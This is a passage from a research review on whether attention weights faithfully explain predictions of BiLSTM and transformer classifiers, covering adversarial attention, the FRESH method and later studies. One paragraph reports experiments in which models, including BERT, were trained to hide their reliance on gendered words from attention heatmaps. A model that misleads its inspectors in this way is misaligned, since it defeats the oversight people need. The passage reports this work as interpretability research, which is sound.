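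The IMDB results are much better evidence. The adversary there was as accurate as the base model, yet the MLP scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, against 0.905 with the base model's. The SST results support the same conclusion, though the adversary there was slightly weaker.

The Anemia dataset gave the opposite result. The adversary was as accurate as the base model, its weights were far from the base model's, and they guided the MLP just as well (0.932 against 0.931). By Wiegreffe and Pinter's own standard, this is a real alternative. They explain Anemia as an outlier. Most of its examples are positive, and positive summaries tend to contain a handful of telling words, so they argue that the adversary stayed closer to the original weights than on the other datasets. It was only slightly closer, with a JSD of 0.58 compared with 0.61 to 0.65 on the others, and that is still more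 than four fifths of the maximum.

The IMDB result also supports both sides. An MLP gets little from the adversary's weights because the words they highlight carry little information on their own. The adversary itself predicts well, presumably because its hidden states carry evidence from elsewhere in the review. This is the same problem as with "waste" and "was", now in a complete trained BiLSTM, and a heatmap from such a network would mislead its reader. Ordinary training, however, did lead to weights on informative words, so attention in these base models was not usually a poor guide to the evidence.

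Wiegreffe and Pinter's conclusion is more moderate than their title. They confirm that "adversarial distributions can be found for LSTM models in some classification tasks", and say this should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide the one true, faithful account of a prediction. They also argue that trained attention learns something meaningful about the link between words and predictions, which an adversary cannot easily imitate. The guide scores support this on IMDB and SST, but not on Anemia.

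### How far the results reach

All the texts were in English, all the tasks had two classes, and all the base models were single-layer BiLSTMs. Pinter had said that adversarial weights should be easiest to find in two-class tasks, so attention might hold up better on other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) hints at this. It applied the trained adversary to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the adversary failed to produce different attention weights. The weights may be harder to change on those tasks, or the training method may not suit them.

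The individual numbers are also noisy. On SST, raising $\lambda$ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 increased the average JSD from 0.150 to 0.514, and raising $\lambda$ slightly further reduced the JSD to 0.420. Wiegreffe and Pinter also chose the best point in training for SST by its loss on the test set, which biases the results in the adversary's favor.

Wiegreffe and Pinter did not ask people to judge any heatmaps, although they had argued that plausibility requires human evaluation. Madsen and colleagues add that an adversary trained with a different loss is no longer the model whose attention is being questioned. They accept the experiment as a criticism of Jain and Wallace's search but reject it as a measure of faithfulness. This seems right, because the adversary only shows what a BiLSTM could do, while someone with a heatmap wants to know what one particular BiLSTM did.

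### The talk in Hong Kong

Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper had a talk slot on 5 November 2019 in Hong Kong at EMNLP, a leading natural language processing conference. The programme in the Association for Computational Linguistics' *EMNLP-IJCNLP 2019* (2019) lists it in the opening session on machine learning, directly before a paper Wallace co-wrote on another subject. The organisers gave talks to 9 percent of the long papers they reviewed.

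In their slides, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave three criteria for attention to be a *faithful* explanation. Attention should be necessary for good performance and hard to manipulate, and its weights should remain useful out of context, as they do when they guide an MLP. The comparison of random seeds became a reference point for judging manipulation.

Diabetes comes closest to meeting all three, at least for patients who have the disease. On IMDB, attention is useful and its weights work out of context, but an equally accurate model can attend to very different words. On SST, attention is barely needed, and its weights are the easiest to change. Wiegreffe and Pinter told their audience that the results were "highly task-dependent" and recommended that researchers run these checks on their own models, starting with whether the task needs attention at all.

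## Where did the authors and other researchers take the question next?

In 2020, Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace published *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* together. They still found a use for attention, but early in the paper they called it misleading to colour the words of a text by attention weight and present the result as an explanation, citing both 2019 papers in support. Their reason was the mixing of information behind the "waste" and "was" example, an argument that Pinter and Wiegreffe were now making too.

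### A classifier that sees only a snippet

Their method, FRESH, uses BERT, a network of the transformer type. Transformers have no recurrent part. Every layer uses attention to mix information between positions, and each layer has several attention modules, called heads, working in parallel. FRESH has three stages:

1. An ordinary classifier learns the task from whole texts, but serves only to score the words. The scores can be gradients or attention weights. For attention, Jain and colleagues took the weights that a special marker at the start of the text gives to each word in the second-to-last layer, and averaged them over the heads.
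2. An extractor keeps either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken span with the highest total score. The snippet's length is fixed in advance, at 10 to 30 percent of the text.
3. A new classifier learns the task from the snippets alone, and sees only snippets when it makes predictions.

The scores don't need to be faithful. Suppose the scoring model relied mainly on "gripping" but its attention picked out "superb". A heatmap of that attention would misdescribe the scoring model. But the final classifier receives only "superb", so it can't have used any other word.

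The guarantee covers only this final classifier, so it doesn't help someone who wants to understand an existing model. Jain and colleagues also concede that FRESH doesn't show why the extractor chose a snippet or how the classifier uses it. And as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with the MLP, the scoring model has read the whole text, so its choice of words can itself signal the answer. Training the models separately doesn't reward the scoring model for signaling the answer this way, but doesn't prevent it either.

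Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five English datasets, two of which are new to this report. Evidence Inference tests whether a model can tell what a clinical trial found about a treatment, and MultiRC tests whether it can tell if an answer to a question about a passage is correct. The table gives F1 averaged over the classes, for whichever way of choosing the snippet scored higher.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Whole text | Attention snippets | Gradient snippets |
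|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Movies | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Attention did clearly better than gradients on SST and AG News, but worse on MultiRC. The gap on Evidence Inference means little, since the attention score there ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 across training runs. On SST, where sentences average 17 tokens, the classifier scored 0.81 using only about three tokens.

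FRESH removes words entirely, whereas the MLP test only gave them low weights. Both results show that attention often finds useful words, but not that the scoring model relied on them.

Jain and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge whether each of 100 film reviews was positive by reading only snippets from it. The workers were right for 92 percent of the reviews when they read FRESH's unbroken spans, and for 84 percent when they read random spans of the same length. On MultiRC the figures were 69 and 65 percent. FRESH's snippets were therefore reasonably plausible, but much of that plausibility came from their length.

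In April 2020, Wiegreffe and Pinter explained their paper to general readers on AIhub. They imagined an AI system that predicts rain on the grounds that the god of thunder is angry. That explanation is implausible, but if the system really works this way, its designer needs to know. They also cautioned against "a one-size-fits-all stance" on attention, since their results had varied with the task.

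### What other researchers added

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) had meanwhile tested attention by setting some of a trained model's attention weights to zero, rescaling the rest to sum to 1, and checking whether the predicted class changed. This method used no adversarial search. Their tasks had five or ten classes, so Pinter's point that two-class tasks make attention easy to replace applies less here.

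They removed hidden states one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the prediction changed, then repeated the test in an order based on gradients. In every model with an encoder that mixes information between positions, the gradient order changed the prediction sooner at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. The gradients had an advantage because they estimated how the decision would respond to a change in each weight, which is nearly what the test measures. Even so, the words shown darkest in an attention heatmap were often not the ones the prediction depended on.

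Without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith suggested that recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many hidden states, so that removing a few makes little difference. This fits Jain and Wallace's finding that attention agreed much better with gradients when the encoder processed each word separately.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention as an explanation. A developer who wants to know which input words mattered most can use saliency methods, such as gradients and erasing words, which are designed to find them. These methods generally follow the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe one step in the middle. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients when they could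 have used the gradients, which take about one line of code to compute.

This is a good practical argument, though it leaves open whether the saliency scores are faithful. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that erasing a word can produce a text unlike anything in the model's training data, so a change in the prediction may not mean that the word was important. They also accept that scores for separate words are an explanation only in a narrow sense.

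*Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 review by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, describes a 2021 study in which Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other explanation methods and found only slight agreement among them all. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods is not a good test of an explanation. If they are right, attention's weak correlation with gradients matters less than either Jain and Wallace or Wiegreffe and Pinter thought. But Jain and Wallace's two comparison measures did agree fairly well with each other, so their result still matters to some extent.

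Bibal and colleagues also report work by Vashishth and colleagues (2019) suggesting that the answer depends on the task. Changing a model's attention weights greatly reduces its performance when it translates or compares two texts, but does little harm when it classifies a single text. Most of the 2019 experiments were on single-text classification, where attention matters least.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) replaced experiments with algebra. Its model has a single layer of attention, as in the 2019 classifiers, but several heads and no recurrent encoder. For one head, the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to the vector $e_t$ for word $t$ is

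$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{W_\ell (v_t - \tilde{v})}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_k^\top q \right]$$

Here $v_t = W_v e_t$ is the vector that the attention weight multiplies, $\tilde{v}$ is the weighted sum of these vectors, and $W_\ell$ is the output layer. The remaining symbols, $W_k$, $q$ and $d$, belong to the scoring function. The first term in the brackets reflects the word's direct effect on the output, and the second reflects how changing the word would change the attention it receives. Both are multiplied by $\alpha_t$, which explains why attention and gradients are somewhat correlated. But both also depend on the output layer, which a heatmap does not show.

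The same analysis covers LIME, a method that deletes random words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Apart from a correction for the placeholder that replaces each deleted word, LIME's score for a word is roughly proportional to $\alpha_t W_\ell v_t$, the attention weight times the word's push on the output. In the earlier three-word review, these products are 1.6 for "superb", 0.2 for "gripping" and −0.1 for "overlong". "Gripping" and "overlong" push in opposite directions, but an attention heatmap gives them the same colour because each has a weight of 0.1. At least in a one-layer model, attention weights leave out each word's push on the output, though the algebra doesn't show that LIME or gradients give a complete explanation.

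### Jain and Wiegreffe look back

The organisers of a workshop at EMNLP 2023 invited researchers who had often disagreed in their work to reflect on that work together, according to NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research*. Jain and Wiegreffe gave the talk on attention. Their slides, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023), also summarize the two Medium posts from 2019.

According to the slides, Pinter had also criticized the correlation experiments in his post, arguing that rank correlation is not always appropriate and that baselines were missing. The reply, posted on Jain's Medium account, granted that a long tail of small weights can artificially lower the correlation. It also discussed whether gradients and leave-one-out agree. That comparison may have helped persuade Wiegreffe and Pinter, who in August called the correlation experiments convincing.

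Jain and Wallace also conceded in their reply that they had assumed any explanation must be faithful without making this clear enough, which fits their adding the word "faithful" in version 3. They agreed that researchers should examine the attention model rather than a heatmap taken from it, and that a prediction can have several valid causes. But they asked why, in that case, researchers kept publishing heatmaps of a few examples, and whether attention shows which cause the model used. The second question is harder for Pinter because his point that attention offers "an explanation" doesn't answer it.

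By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation, depending on the dataset and model. They were more cautious about the steep curves that had seemed to favour attention, because the differences in prediction were small and the variation between random seeds was high. They said that for the tasks researchers now cared about, attention was "no longer very useful for instance-level explanations", meaning explanations of single predictions.

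### From BiLSTMs to transformers

A BiLSTM classifier computes one set of attention weights per text. Jain and Wiegreffe calculated that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, 40 layers and 40 heads per layer computes about 160,000 sets for a text of 100 tokens. Anyone who wants a single heatmap has to choose among these sets or combine them, and different choices can highlight different words.

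The problem of mixed information carries over, and is probably worse, because the mixing happens again in every layer. Adversarial attention carries over too. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments in which Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of model, including BERT, to give little attention to words such as gendered pronouns. The models still relied on those words, but the heatmaps led people to think that they didn't. This is a stronger demonstration than Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary because the experimenters knew which words the models were using. But both experiments manipulated attention deliberately, so neither shows what ordinary training usually produces.

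The 2019 figures do not carry over to transformers, where a high weight can be an even weaker sign of importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the heads with the highest average attention weights are not always the most important, and that some can be removed with almost no effect. *Contribution Weights* (2026) tests a measure that also accounts for the size and direction of the vectors that the weights multiply. When tokens were removed in order of importance, this measure predicted the effect better than raw attention weights did for every model, dataset and removal rate tested, as the 2024 algebra would suggest.

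Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four language models. They did this before the softmax, in every layer and head, which increased the attention on these tokens by 16 to 24 percent. If attention showed how much the models relied on these tokens, the predictions should have changed noticeably. There was no effect in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, some sign of harm in the larger one, and a mixed effect in OPT that came to about zero. However, adding commas at clause boundaries improved the models' predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of what their hidden states compute, not because of the attention they receive.

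That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. An increase of about a fifth is mild compared with the swaps of 2019. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed it only for tokens five positions away, whereas they report the missing effects at 40 to 90 positions. They ran each LLaMA model with only two random seeds, and the largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. Pinter's earlier objection also applies, because they altered the attention after training.

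Attention weights can still be useful inputs to a trained explanation method. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats simple averaging over heads as unreliable and instead learns how much to rely on each head from experiments that remove parts of the input. The resulting scores match those of removal methods that need much more computation. *Learning to Explain* (2026) also learns from attention patterns, but it is trained to predict which words people marked as important. Because the first method aims at faithfulness and the second at plausibility, similar heatmaps from the two could mean quite different things.

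In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note that researchers still present attention patterns as maps of which inputs matter, but now more often check them with causal experiments. Researchers still have no agreed test of faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, from November 2026, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

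*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition of explanation that bears directly on Pinter's objection. An explanation must predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and the model must have been trained to handle that kind of intervention. Jain and Wallace's swapped attention weights fail the second condition because the rest of the network was never trained with them. Cutting a text down to a snippet, as FRESH does, comes much closer to meeting it because the final classifier is trained only on snippets.
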